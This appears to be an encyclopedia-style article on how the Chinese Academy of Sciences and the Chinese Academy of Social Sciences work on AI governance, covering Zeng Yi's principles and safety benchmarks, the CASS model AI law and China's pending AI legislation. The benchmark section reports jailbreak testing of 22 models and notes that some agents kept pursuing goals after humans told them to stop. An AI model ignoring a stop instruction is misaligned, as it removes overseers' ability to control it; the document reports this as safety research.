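# The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in AI governance

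## Two academies with similar names, and how they are confused

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS, 中国科学院) and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS, 中国社会科学院) are state research organisations headquartered in Beijing. CAS is China's national academy for natural science and technology. CASS covers law, philosophy, economics and the other social sciences. Both answer to the State Council, China's cabinet, and advise the government.

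Both also work on AI governance, meaning the laws, ethical rules and technical safeguards for building and using artificial intelligence. Zeng Yi, a CAS researcher, has led work on AI principles and safety. A CASS-led group of scholars wrote an unofficial "model law" on AI in 2023. That year the two academies signed a set of state rules on ethics review, and in 2026 CAS signed another set without CASS.

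There is very little evidence that Western reporting often confuses CAS with CASS, though the belief is common and easy to understand. People also commonly assume that CAS does the technical work while CASS does the legal and ethical work.

### What each academy is

CAS is by far the larger academy. Founded in November 1949, it now has 106 research institutes, two universities, 71,300 full-time staff and 79,000 graduate students, making it the largest research organisation in the world. Its 2023 budget was 171 billion yuan. It has worked on computing since 1956, when it set up an institute of computing technology in Beijing. Its members, called academicians, hold their title for life and have a duty to take on consulting and evaluation work, through which they can influence state policy on science and technology.

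CASS has the rank of a ministry. South-South Galaxy's *Chinese Academy of Social Sciences*, a profile in an online directory for cooperation among developing countries, lists six academic divisions and 41 research institutes. By a 2012 count, CASS had just over 3,200 resident scholars. That figure is not exactly comparable with the CAS staff total, but the two academies clearly differ in size.

CASS scholars have still had unusual access to the Communist Party's top leaders. The Politburo, the party's leading body, holds study sessions at which outside experts brief it. Between December 2002 and April 2016, 32 of those experts came from CASS and 13 came from the next largest source, a research centre of the State Council. Chen Daoyin, a former professor at the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, however, describes CASS as mainly a place for formulating party ideology.

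Access to officials does not necessarily bring influence over AI policy. *AI Safety in China #1*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, describes CASS in a footnote as prominent and influential. But it says that, as of summer 2023, observers had not generally seen CASS as a key actor in Chinese AI policy. A CASS name on an AI document therefore indicates that well-connected people wrote it, but is weaker evidence that officials will adopt it.

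### One academy until 1977

The names resemble each other because CASS used to be part of CAS. According to *Milestones*, from CASS's own university (UCASS), CAS acquired a Department of Philosophy and Social Sciences in 1955, and CASS replaced it in 1977. CASS's first president, Hu Qiaomu, was an aide to Deng Xiaoping and had earlier helped him revise a plan for overhauling CAS.

The Institute of Law, whose cyber-law office published the model law, also moved from CAS to CASS. *中国法学四十年* (Zhang and Liu, 1989), a survey by two CASS authors of forty years of Chinese legal scholarship, records that CAS founded the institute in 1958. A political campaign the year before had branded a number of law professors "rightists", and topics such as the presumption of innocence had become forbidden. The institute stopped work altogether during the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, and came under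 CASS when CASS opened in 1977. Because the institute belonged to CAS for its first nineteen years, a footnote from 1960 that calls it the CAS Institute of Law is correct.

Zhang and Liu also describe a practice that matters for AI. By the 1980s, lawmakers were consulting legal scholars, asking them for material and involving them in drafting laws. The scholars saw this as an important part of their job.

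### Scholars' drafts, ministry rules and statutes

Chinese academics write scholars' drafts to inform lawmakers. A scholars' draft is a complete proposed statute, with chapters and numbered articles, but it has no legal force. Many countries have no close equivalent, and foreign readers can easily mistake one for an official document.

Some of these drafts feed directly into the official bill and others have little effect, as Webster and Zhou explain in *Forum*, a set of expert comments that Stanford University's DigiChina project published in August 2023. Their example of the second outcome is a CASS draft of a law protecting personal information. A team there produced it in 2005 at the request of a government office, but the effort then stalled until officials resumed it in the late 2010s. By then, technology and law had changed so much that little of the 2005 text is visible in the statute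 that took effect in 2021.

Rules issued by ministries are binding. Science and Technology Daily (2023) lists the levels of Chinese legal norms, which run from laws through administrative regulations and local regulations to departmental regulations and below. Most of China's AI-specific rules so far are departmental regulations. Several bodies often issue one jointly, and each body named under the text is a co-issuing body. In a typical case, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures on generative AI with six other departments.

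A statute ranks above all of these, and only the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, or its Standing Committee can pass one. China has no general AI statute. In June 2023, Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* reported, based on a State Council plan, that a draft would reach the Standing Committee by the end of the year. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that AI legislation appears in the NPC's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but that no official draft is public.

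The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, the same day the CASS group released its model law, which made the two texts easier to confuse. Only the Interim Measures were legally binding, and they applied to every company that offered generative AI to the Chinese public.

Translation adds a difficulty in all three kinds of text. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers who work on AI usually distinguish safety, which concerns harm that a system causes by accident or by its own behaviour, from security, which concerns attackers, leaks and threats to the state. A Chinese drafter can write *anquan* without specifying which is meant, but the translator has to choose. Global Times translates an aim of the State Council's 2017 AI plan as the ability to assess and control "AI security". Concordia AI translates the same word as "safety" in the title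 of a forum it co-hosted in June 2023, "AI Safety and Alignment" (AI安全与对齐). *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), a paper on how different countries' rules would cope with new ways of building AI, gives both words, saying that China's draft law would have companies promote the "safety (or security)" of their systems.

The choice of word can change what a reader thinks a rule is for. The English text of the model law calls for "security assessments", a term that does not by itself show which risks are meant. Concordia AI judged that these assessments probably concern cybersecurity, data protection, privacy and discrimination more than the loss of control over advanced AI.

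### Why the two are easy to mix up

In English, the academies' names differ only by the word "Social", and their abbreviations, CAS and CASS, by one letter. The same is true of their universities, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS) and the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (UCASS).

The two academies' fields also overlap more than their names suggest. UCAS teaches law. UCAS's *Department of Law & Intellectual Property Right* describes a department of twelve teachers that grew partly out of CAS's policy and management institutes and works on intellectual property, competition law and the law of science and technology. Ma Yide, a UCAS professor and NPC deputy, argued in China Daily's *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (2025) that China had to strengthen its legal framework quickly as AI developed. Ma's affiliation with the "Academy of Sciences" is correct,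 though a reader who sees it in a discussion of AI legislation might suspect a slip for "Social Sciences".

Both academies also work in philosophy. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Weiwen Duan*, Duan Weiwen directs the department for the philosophy of science and technology at CASS's Institute of Philosophy and studies the ethics of big data and AI. CAS also has philosophers. Chuang Liu, affiliated with Fudan University and CAS, was on the programme committee of PHAI (2025), a conference on philosophy and AI. In 1980, a CAS journal of the philosophy of science, the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, convened China's first annual national symposium on AI.

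Accurate news reports can also add to the confusion. In June 2023, Global Times quoted Zhu Tingshao, a research fellow at the CAS Institute of Psychology, in a story on the planned AI law. Zhu warned that criminals would use AI as an "accelerator" and said that an up-to-date law would keep the industry on a healthy path. The newspaper gave Zhu's affiliation correctly, but anyone who skimmed the story and then read about an academy's draft AI law in August could reasonably have assumed it was the same academy.

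CAS's name also appears on policy papers. ChinAI (2023), a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, carried part of a November 2023 report on how to govern large AI models. The Key Laboratory of Intelligent Algorithm Security at CAS's Institute of Computing Technology wrote the report with a think tank under the industry ministry.

### How often the mistake reaches print

Confusing the two academies could easily lead a writer to credit the model law to CAS or place Zeng Yi at CASS. Searches of the open web and of research preprints found no examples of the first error, though newspaper archives may contain some. There seems to be no published count of such errors.

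Correct attributions are easy to find. Within days of the model law's release, Trivium China's *An artificial artificial intelligence law* (2023), dated 18 August, credited it to "the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS)" and said that policymakers had not written it. DigiChina's English text, *Translation* (2023), names the CASS research project in its heading. Webster and Zhou identify the team's leader as Zhou Hui of CASS's Cyber and Information Law Research Office. Concordia AI's newsletter covers both academies in one issue, which makes confusion slightly easier, but it correctly places Zeng Yi at the CAS Institute of Automation and the model law at CASS. A footnote gives the drafting office's full Chinese name.

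Less specialized publications also named the right academy. In *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), the American law firm Akin Gump credited the September revision to a CASS research team. Financial Advisor, an American magazine for money managers, reported that "the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) released a model AI law" in August.

These sources also place individual scholars at the right academy. *Yi Zeng*, a profile from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists Zeng Yi at CAS. The Fudan University report *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026) still lists Duan Weiwen at CASS. *Berggruen Institute Announces 2018-2019 Class of Fellows in U.S. and China*, a post on the philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, correctly lists the philosopher Zhao Tingyang at CASS and Zeng Yi at CAS in the same sentence.

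A dozen or so correct texts are not enough evidence that errors are rare, particularly when most of the writers study China professionally. The two academies are easy to confuse, but nobody has documented how often people confuse them, so any claim that it happens often is a guess.

Two other papers credit the right academy but give a misleading impression of what the document is. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), on policy in the EU, China and the US, states that the State Council and CASS "have announced intentions of working towards" a national AI law, as though they were partners in a government project. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* says that "the official version of the law" is not out yet, which makes the scholars' text sound like an early version of that law.

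The same confusion affects a separate scholars' draft that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated. The introduction to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* calls it "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", although the document's own title labels it a draft for suggestions from scholars. Mistaking a scholars' draft for a government bill misrepresents the state's intentions, which is arguably a more serious error for anyone trying to predict Chinese law than misidentifying the authors by confusing CAS with CASS.

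### How to tell them apart

The Chinese name is the most reliable way to tell the two academies apart. CASS has two extra characters, 社会 ("social"), in its full name, and the common short forms are 中科院 for CAS and 社科院 for CASS. Chinese affiliations list units from largest to smallest, so 中国社会科学院法学研究所网络与信息法研究室 names the academy (CASS), then the institute (Law), then the office (Cyber and Information Law). When only English is available, the institute's name usually shows which academy is meant.

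| | CAS | CASS |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese name | 中国科学院 | 中国社会科学院 |
| Institutes active on AI questions | Automation, Computing Technology, Psychology | Law, Philosophy |
| Academy's web domain | cas.cn | cass.cn |
| University's web domain | ucas.ac.cn | ucass.edu.cn |

Provinces and some cities have their own academies of social sciences, many with law institutes. When 社科院 follows the name of a province or city, such as Shanghai, it refers to one of these local academies, not to either of the two national academies.

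## AI principles and safety research at the Chinese Academy of Sciences

In 2019 Zeng Yi, a professor at the CAS Institute of Automation, led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a short statement of how people should develop, use and govern AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) led their release on 25 May. Despite its name, BAAI belongs to neither national academy. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of Chinese organisations that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, describes BAAI as a government-backed institute that develops large models and brings Chinese and foreign scientists together to discuss AI risks.

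The CAS Institute of Automation and Institute of Computing Technology endorsed the principles on the day of release, as did Tsinghua University, Peking University and an industry alliance. The published list of endorsers gives only examples, and CAS as a whole is not among them. Calling these "the CAS principles" would therefore be imprecise, although a CAS professor did more than anyone else to shape them.

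### What the principles ask for

Seven of the fifteen principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. The principles have no legal force and set no penalties.

Under the principles, researchers should respect human privacy, dignity and autonomy, consider the ethical, legal and social effects of their products, and work to reduce the risks. They should also make systems fairer and easier to explain and audit, and share open platforms to prevent data monopolies. Under "Control Risks", the most technical principle, they should continuously work to make systems more robust, reliable and controllable. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and the English version of this principle uses "security" for data, "safety" for a system's surroundings, and both for the system itself.

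Users should know enough about a system to run it as its designers intended. People whose rights or interests it affects should give informed consent, and should be able to withdraw their data or stop the service when something unexpected happens.

On governance, the principles urge caution about applications that could have a huge impact on employment. They call for cooperation across disciplines and borders to avoid a "malicious AI race", rules that match the state of the technology without hindering its proper use, and more detailed guidelines for particular fields.

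The last principle, "Long-term Planning", encourages continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's, and of superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. It also calls for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial to society and nature. This means that a Chinese statement of principles backed by two CAS institutes addressed concerns about very advanced AI in 2019. However, the principle calls only for research and planning, and does not specify any capabilities that developers should avoid building or tests that systems should pass beforehand.

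This was not the only ethical and political work at CAS, so calling it the technical academy describes only part of what it does. BrainCog, the website of Zeng's research group, places an International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance inside the Institute of Automation and lists Zeng as a professor in the School of Humanities at CAS's university. CAS also has its own ethics committee for information technology and AI, which Zeng has chaired since 2021, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*. The academy has also co-issued state ethics rules.

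### The computing institute's report on large models

The Institute of Computing Technology works closer to regulation. Its algorithm security laboratory wrote the November 2023 *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)* with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a ministry think tank. The report covers the tools a regulator can use before a model is released, while it is in service, and after it has produced something harmful.

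Filing is the main regulatory tool before a service is released. The Interim Measures on generative AI require a company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people to give the internet regulator details of its algorithm, including a safety self-assessment. By November 2023 the regulator had issued 151 filing numbers for software that generates or alters media, 100 of them for generative AI. Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai accounted for 87% of the generative AI filings.

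Evaluation of large models was weaker. Most tests took their questions from examinations and measured ability rather than safety. Testers had no common method, developers could inflate their scores, and one model ranked tenth in one list and near the top of another. The computing institute, an electronics standards institute and 33 other organisations had already helped to write a national standard for assessing the security of machine-learning algorithms, but China had no separate standard for large models.

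The report compares two techniques for tracing harmful output. The first is an invisible watermark, which the developer must agree to embed and which works better for images and video than for text. The second is a detector that looks for statistical traces in the content itself. The computing institute's tool, LLMDet, does this for text and is designed to identify which model produced it. The report acknowledges that detection is difficult, noting that a detector from OpenAI recognised only 26% of AI-written text.

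The recommendations go well beyond computing and include advancing an AI law, adding an exception for text and data mining to the Copyright Law, and running supervised trials of new rules in fields such as media, education and medicine. Companies that manage compliance well would face reduced liability. A CAS computing laboratory thus put its name to legislative proposals three months after the CASS group published its model law. It is unclear how much of the legal thinking came from CAS, because its co-author, CAICT's Institute of Policy and Economics, would have been the natural choice to write those parts.

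*Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that the report also discusses humans losing control over AI systems, but credits it to CAICT alone. This omits the science academy's role in a policy document, a different error from confusing the academy with CASS. The laboratory's name may also have changed. Bi, a doctoral student at the institute, belongs to a "CAS Key Laboratory of AI Security" there, which could be the same group or a newer one.

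### Testing models and safeguards

CAS researchers also build the kind of safety tests that the 2023 report found lacking. The broadest recent example is *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Zeng's group. It sorts AI risks into 20 categories, called pillars, which are divided into 94 subcategories. Seven pillars cover basic safety, such as privacy, illegal use and the behaviour of AI agents acting on their own. Five cover newer risks, including robots, scientific misuse and catastrophic loss of control. The other eight cover areas of use such as medicine, finance and law.

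The researchers ran the tests on 22 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen families. They then applied five kinds of jailbreak, techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and measured how often the attacks succeeded.

In an overall ranking of 18 of the models, the Claude models were safest, with the DeepSeek and GPT models level or close behind. Jailbreaks changed the order considerably. Llama models did well when testers asked for harmful content directly, but under jailbreak attacks their failure rate on basic safety rose several-fold, and in some cases by orders of magnitude, while Claude's rate sometimes fell. Nearly all the models did well on basic content and on the areas of use, and much worse on autonomous action, science, robots, social manipulation and existential risks. In some agent tasks, models kept pursuing a goal after a human had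 told them to stop.

One comparison bears on the dispute over whether making models better at reasoning makes them less safe. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long chains of reasoning, did worse on several safety measures than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2. Tong and colleagues take this as support for a trade-off between performance and safety, but the evidence is thin because it comes from two versions of one model. Their results also include a counterexample, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which resisted attacks on basic safety markedly better than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. How a model is tuned seems to matter at least as much as how capable it is. The ranking only compares models with one another, so a high place does not show that a model is safe enough to use.

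CAS researchers outside Zeng's group also work on safety. *Libra* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the academy's Institute of Information Engineering, presents a safeguard for Chinese-language models, which is a separate system that screens content for harm. It also presents a test for such safeguards, with more than 5,700 specialist-labelled samples in seven harm scenarios. The researchers call it the first test designed for safeguards that handle Chinese content. It is narrower than the test from Zeng's group but much closer to what a company needs when it puts a chatbot online.

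### A city institute and a shared laboratory

*ForesightSafety Bench* shows how hard it can be to say which organisation did a piece of work. Of its 21 authors, 18 list Zeng's laboratory at the CAS Institute of Automation as an affiliation, 20 list the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), and 17 list both. Beijing-AISI hosts the project's website.

Beijing-AISI is a city body. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it, according to the website of Liu Chao Lab, a psychology group at Beijing Normal University that works with the institute. The institute invited researchers from several organisations to collaborate, including CAS, CAICT, Tsinghua, Peking University and Beijing Normal University. Zeng is its founding dean, which probably explains why people associate it with CAS.

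The city institute also lacks the national role its name suggests. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, or AISIs, in late 2023. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* describes new bodies in Beijing and Shanghai as competing for promotion to the national level, and notes that Beijing-AISI hosted a meeting with the UK institute in October 2024.

Beijing-AISI was not promoted to national status, at least not at first. When China presented its equivalent of an AISI in February 2025, it was a network of eight existing institutions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that the list included the CAS Institute of Automation but not Beijing-AISI. Zeng was still involved. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names Zeng, as a CAS scientist, among the leaders featured on the network's website.

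The Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, which Zeng directs, belongs to both CAS and the city. According to Liu Chao Lab's *Laboratory Profile*, the CAS Institute of Automation leads it, and Peking University and Beijing Normal University are co-founders. It has more than 50 researchers in fields from AI to brain science and ethics. The city unveiled it on 29 March 2025 in a group of seven Beijing key laboratories, and its stated aim is a "Beijing Approach" to controlling advanced AI.

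"Superalignment" means keeping AI that is more capable than humans in line with human interests. It usually relies on external supervision by people, or by weaker AI systems that people trust. The laboratory wants to add an internal mechanism, so that a system has its own reasons to behave well. *Redefining Superalignment* (2025), a position paper by the laboratory's Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, sets out the broader aim of moving from "weak-to-strong alignment" to a "sustainable symbiotic society" of humans and AI.

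Zeng described the internal part at a Beijing forum in July 2026 (招, 刘 and 孔, 2026, *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*). Zeng argued that developers should give models a capacity for self-perception, perspective-taking and empathy, from which moral judgement could develop, but that outside rules would still be necessary. Zeng's team had compiled 176 patterns of bad human behaviour and had so far seen fewer than 30 of them in large models. Zeng inferred that many risks had yet to surface. That may be right, since models learn from human writing, but the count could also mean that models do not pick up all of these behaviours.

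### One professor, many posts

Zeng's career accounts for much of the overlap between these bodies. A biography, *Professor Yi Zeng*, lists CAS, city and United Nations roles side by side, and BrainCog's pages add more. Sorted by the organisation behind each, the main posts that Zeng has held are these:

| Post | Organisation |
|---|---|
| Director, Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab | CAS Institute of Automation |
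| Founding director, International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance | CAS Institute of Automation |
| Chair, ethics committee for information technology and AI | CAS |
| Director, superalignment laboratory | Beijing key laboratory led by the CAS Institute of Automation |
| Founding dean, Beijing-AISI | City of Beijing |
| Member, High-Level Advisory Body on AI | United Nations |
| Expert on AI ethics | UNESCO |
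| Expert on AI in health | World Health Organization |
| Chair professor, Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence | Renmin University of China |

Zeng also sits on national committees for AI governance and science ethics.

Zeng holds the UN posts as an individual expert, and what Zeng says in them is not CAS policy. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, cites Zeng's briefing to the UN Security Council. Zeng told the council that AI would pose a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that nobody had given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". Zeng also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and a statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. MIRI identifies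 Zeng by affiliation with the CAS research centre. The briefing is good evidence that a well-connected Chinese scientist can express such fears in a major international forum, but weak evidence of CAS's position, because so large an academy does not take its position from the director of one centre.

Even Zeng's personal link to CAS became less clear during 2026. On 13 February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) still introduced him as a researcher at the CAS Institute of Automation. On 30 April, he spoke as president of Beijing-AISI at an event on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired on Capitol Hill, according to I-AIIG (2026), a Tsinghua University institute whose dean also took part. By 4 July, his listed affiliation had changed. 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a news report on the World Peace Forum in Beijing, listed him as chair professor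 at Renmin University and head of Beijing-AISI. Chinese academics often hold several positions at once, so this does not prove that Zeng has left CAS, but it is no longer safe to describe him as a current CAS researcher.

The same change appears in two reports from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists Zeng under CAS and Beijing-AISI. Its successor, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), lists him under Renmin University instead of CAS. Four people from CAS's university helped to write the later report, but no CAS research institute appears among the contributors. The philosopher Duan Weiwen also contributed, and the report lists him at a CASS centre for AI research and promotion.

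## The model AI law drafted at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences

Legal scholars at CASS drafted a complete model AI law for China and released version 1.0 in August 2023, as part of a CASS project on how China reviews and regulates the ethics of AI. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the Cyber and Information Law Research Office at the CASS Institute of Law, chaired the project and led the drafting. The group meant the text as a reference for lawmakers and planned from the start to revise it.

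The drafters saw regulation as compatible with the industry's growth. The writer Johanna Costigan reported in DigiChina's *Forum* that Wang Jun, one of the drafters, argued that consumers' distrust was limiting the growth of AI and that clear duties would improve the business environment. A notice from Beijing Normal University, *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0”*, likewise describes the text as balancing development and security. The notice dates the release to 16 August rather than 15 August.

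### How version 1.0 would work

DigiChina published the 73-article text in Chinese and English. Article 12 would put a new National AI Office in charge of both the development and the management of AI, so the same body would promote and regulate the industry. Under Article 51, the office would write rules, organise standards, monitor risks and investigate violations.

The office's main tool would be the negative list, which Articles 23 to 32 set out. Companies would need a permit for any product or service on the list. For everything else they would only have to file details with the authorities. A company with a permit could lawfully offer a listed product, although the name suggests a list of bans and Costigan took it to cover what is "off-limits".

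To draw up the list, the office would weigh how important a kind of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked the system, tampered with it, or obtained or used it illegally. This test fits security better than safety, since it leaves out harm a system might cause by itself.

Companies would need the permit before they began research and development, not just before launch. The binding Interim Measures on generative AI are looser because, as Legal 500 notes, they exclude research that is not open to the public. An applicant would have to be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. It would also need specialist staff, an ethics-review system, technical safeguards and an emergency plan. Under Article 29, it would have to apply again whenever a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changed the risks. Developers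 update large models often, so this clause could be as burdensome as the first application.

Article 43 adds duties for every developer of foundation models, whether or not they are on the list. They would have to manage security risks, set fair rules for companies that build on their models, and stop serving those that seriously break the law. They would also have to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development, and publish a social responsibility report every year. Article 58 of China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law puts very similar duties on the largest internet platforms. The model law, however, has no size threshold and does not define a foundation model, so a small laboratory could face the same duties as a large company.

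Under Article 50, providers of listed products would have to ensure that humans could intervene or take over at any time while a system was running autonomously. For unlisted AI, human control is only a general principle, stated in Article 4. The takeover duty would be hard to meet with some current systems, because when Zeng Yi's group at CAS tested AI agents, some kept pursuing a goal after a human had told them to stop. The draft leaves such engineering problems to others. Articles 39 and 40 require safety assessments and ethics reviews, but only "in accordance with relevant national regulations".

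### A company on the list and a company off it

Suppose a company had revenue of 10 billion yuan last year and wants to develop a product on the negative list. It applies to the National AI Office before starting work. The office has 45 days from accepting the application to decide, and must finish a first check of the papers within the first 10 working days. It can extend the decision by 10 days, so the longest wait for a complete application is 55 days. If the company starts without a permit, Article 63 lets the office stop the work and fine it up to 4% of the previous year's revenue, which in this case is 400 million yuan.

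If the same company's product is off the list, it can launch first and file afterwards.

| | Product on the list | Product off the list |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Permit | None |
| Company's deadline | Apply before starting work | File within 10 working days of launch |
| Authorities' deadline, if the papers are complete | 45 days, or 55 with an extension | 30 working days |
| Penalty for skipping the step | Order to stop and a fine of up to 400 million yuan | Warning and order to correct; up to 1 million yuan for refusing; up to 400 million yuan in serious cases |

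The highest possible fine is therefore the same for both products. The 400 million yuan in the last column comes from Article 61, which allows a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue for serious breaches of most duties. But a company off the list would normally get a chance to correct its mistake before it paid anything.

Article 69 might also allow either company to escape punishment altogether. If an evaluation found that a company's compliance programme met the standard for effectiveness, the authorities would treat its breach as minor and waive the penalty. The article sets no limit on how serious the breach could be. In criminal cases, prosecutors could decide not to approve arrests or bring charges. How well a fine of 400 million yuan deterred companies would therefore depend largely on who did the evaluating and how strictly.

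The penalty articles also contain errors. Article 63 seems meant to enforce the duty to get a permit, which is in Article 24, but it cites Article 32, which is about answering questions from the public. The general fines in Article 61 cover Articles 34 to 51, a range that includes the regulator's own duties but omits Article 33, which requires companies to test a system before release. The drafters probably renumbered the text late. If lawmakers copied it as it stands, a company that skipped the tests would not face the general fines.

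### Four versions in two years

The group published version 1.1 on 7 September 2023, about three weeks after version 1.0. Akin Gump's summary of it mentions safety, the division of responsibilities and legal liability, which were already the main subjects of the earlier version.

Version 2.0, from April 2024, made larger changes. According to Global Times, it added rules on training data and personal information in research and development, protection for AI-generated output, and ways to identify intellectual property infringement. The newspaper linked these additions to industry demand as companies brought AI into more of the economy. The group planned to translate this version into English, French and Spanish.

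Version 3.0 followed on 28 June 2025. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, the record published by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, describes a text that keeps the negative list at its centre but offers companies more help. Small and medium-sized firms would get tax incentives. A "safe harbour" would limit liability for generative AI, particularly where the cause of the harm is uncertain. The drafters also added protection for whistleblowers and a section on users' rights.

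A CASS scholar led the work on the model law, and CAS had no visible role in it, but versions 1.0 and 3.0 do not show whether anyone from CAS took part. The heading of version 1.0 names only the CASS research group. Version 3.0 lists 30 authors without their affiliations. The list does not include Zeng Yi, the CAS psychologist Zhu Tingshao, who commented on the planned law in 2023, or Ma Yide, the law professor at CAS's university. A less prominent CAS researcher could still be on the list.

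Some of the drafters have also published commentary on the model law. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, discuss it alongside case studies of self-driving cars and financial AI, and find that local experiments tend to grow into national standards. All five authors' names match names on the version 3.0 list, so the paper is useful for understanding what the drafters intended but is not an outside assessment.

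### Objections, and what the drafters changed

Specialists who wrote for the DigiChina forum of 23 August 2023 found four main weaknesses in version 1.0. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI and Mingli Shi said that everything depends on what goes on the negative list, and that the draft gives almost no guidance on this. That objection is a little too strong, since Article 23 names the factors to weigh, but a company could not tell from them whether its product would need a permit. Shi also warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology that the drafters wanted to encourage. Article 73 would at least make the office publish the list six months before the law took effect. The version 3.0 record calls the permit system "risk-calibrated" without giving any criteria.

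Shi also doubted that a new office would stop regulators from competing, a problem Chinese writers compare to nine dragons governing the same water. The Personal Information Protection Law gave the Cyberspace Administration a coordinating role, yet several ministries still divide privacy supervision among themselves. Shi argued that the AI office would need explicit powers and that lawmakers would have to limit the powers of existing bodies. Version 1.0 gives the office explicit powers but does not limit those of other departments, since Article 12 only requires them to cooperate. Qiheng Chen, another contributor, thought that defining the office's remit first required deciding which harms from AI existing laws fail to cover. Version 3.0 calls for supervisors with technical ability, which would improve their competence but would not reduce the number of competing regulators.

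Hunter Dorwart, of the law firm Bird & Bird, was concerned about overlap between the model law and data protection law. Companies could build some of the new duties, such as keeping records and telling users how a system works, into their existing practices. Other duties would be harder to reconcile. The two laws divide responsibility between companies differently, which would complicate contracts, and a firm might have to complete several similar filings and security assessments. The rules on personal information in version 2.0 could reduce this overlap or add to it. Version 3.0 addresses the problem more directly with a procedure for checking whether new and existing laws suit AI as it develops, though identifying a conflict would not necessarily resolve it.

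The fourth objection may have had the most effect, since the later text answers it best. Chen noted that version 1.0 treated open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, the same as other models, even though their developers may be researchers who cannot afford continuing compliance work. Version 3.0 includes rules for open-source AI and incentives to produce it. The drafters may have made this change for other reasons, as open-source models had become much more important to Chinese companies by 2025.

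### The rival draft from the law universities

A different group published a scholars' draft on 16 March 2024. CSET's translation lists Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law first among the drafters, followed by Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. The two texts have similar Chinese titles. The CASS text is called a "model law" with "expert suggestions" (人工智能示范法, 专家建议稿), and Zhang's is called an "AI law" with "scholars' suggestions" (人工智能法, 学者建议稿).

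Zhang's group put more weight on liability and copyright than the CASS group, which relied more on permits and a new regulator. Its draft sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse, lets developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases, and protects content that people make with AI's help. It also requires stricter supervision for a category called "critical AI", according to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

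The two groups compete only loosely. Their leaders wrote for the same collection of short essays on whether an AI law was necessary and feasible (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, 2024). The journal's editors observed that most legal academics now wanted faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and rules. The eight contributors came from five universities, CASS and the ministry think tank CAICT, and none came from CAS.

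### The official law in late 2026

China still had no general AI law in early November 2026, more than three years after the State Council planned to send a draft to the legislature. In its March work report, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress promised only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). The report used firmer wording for laws that were close to passing. It promised to make a law against cross-border corruption and to advance one on Antarctic activities, and the committee passed both on 6 November, as People's Daily reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). On AI, the committee ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

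Official language became firmer during the year. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes the legislative plans that the State Council and the Standing Committee published on 11 May. The State Council wanted to speed up comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee was more cautious. It asked the bodies concerned to do research and drafting but set no date for any review. On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, again promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Scholars also keep writing drafts, and Caixin reported another from Zhejiang University in October.

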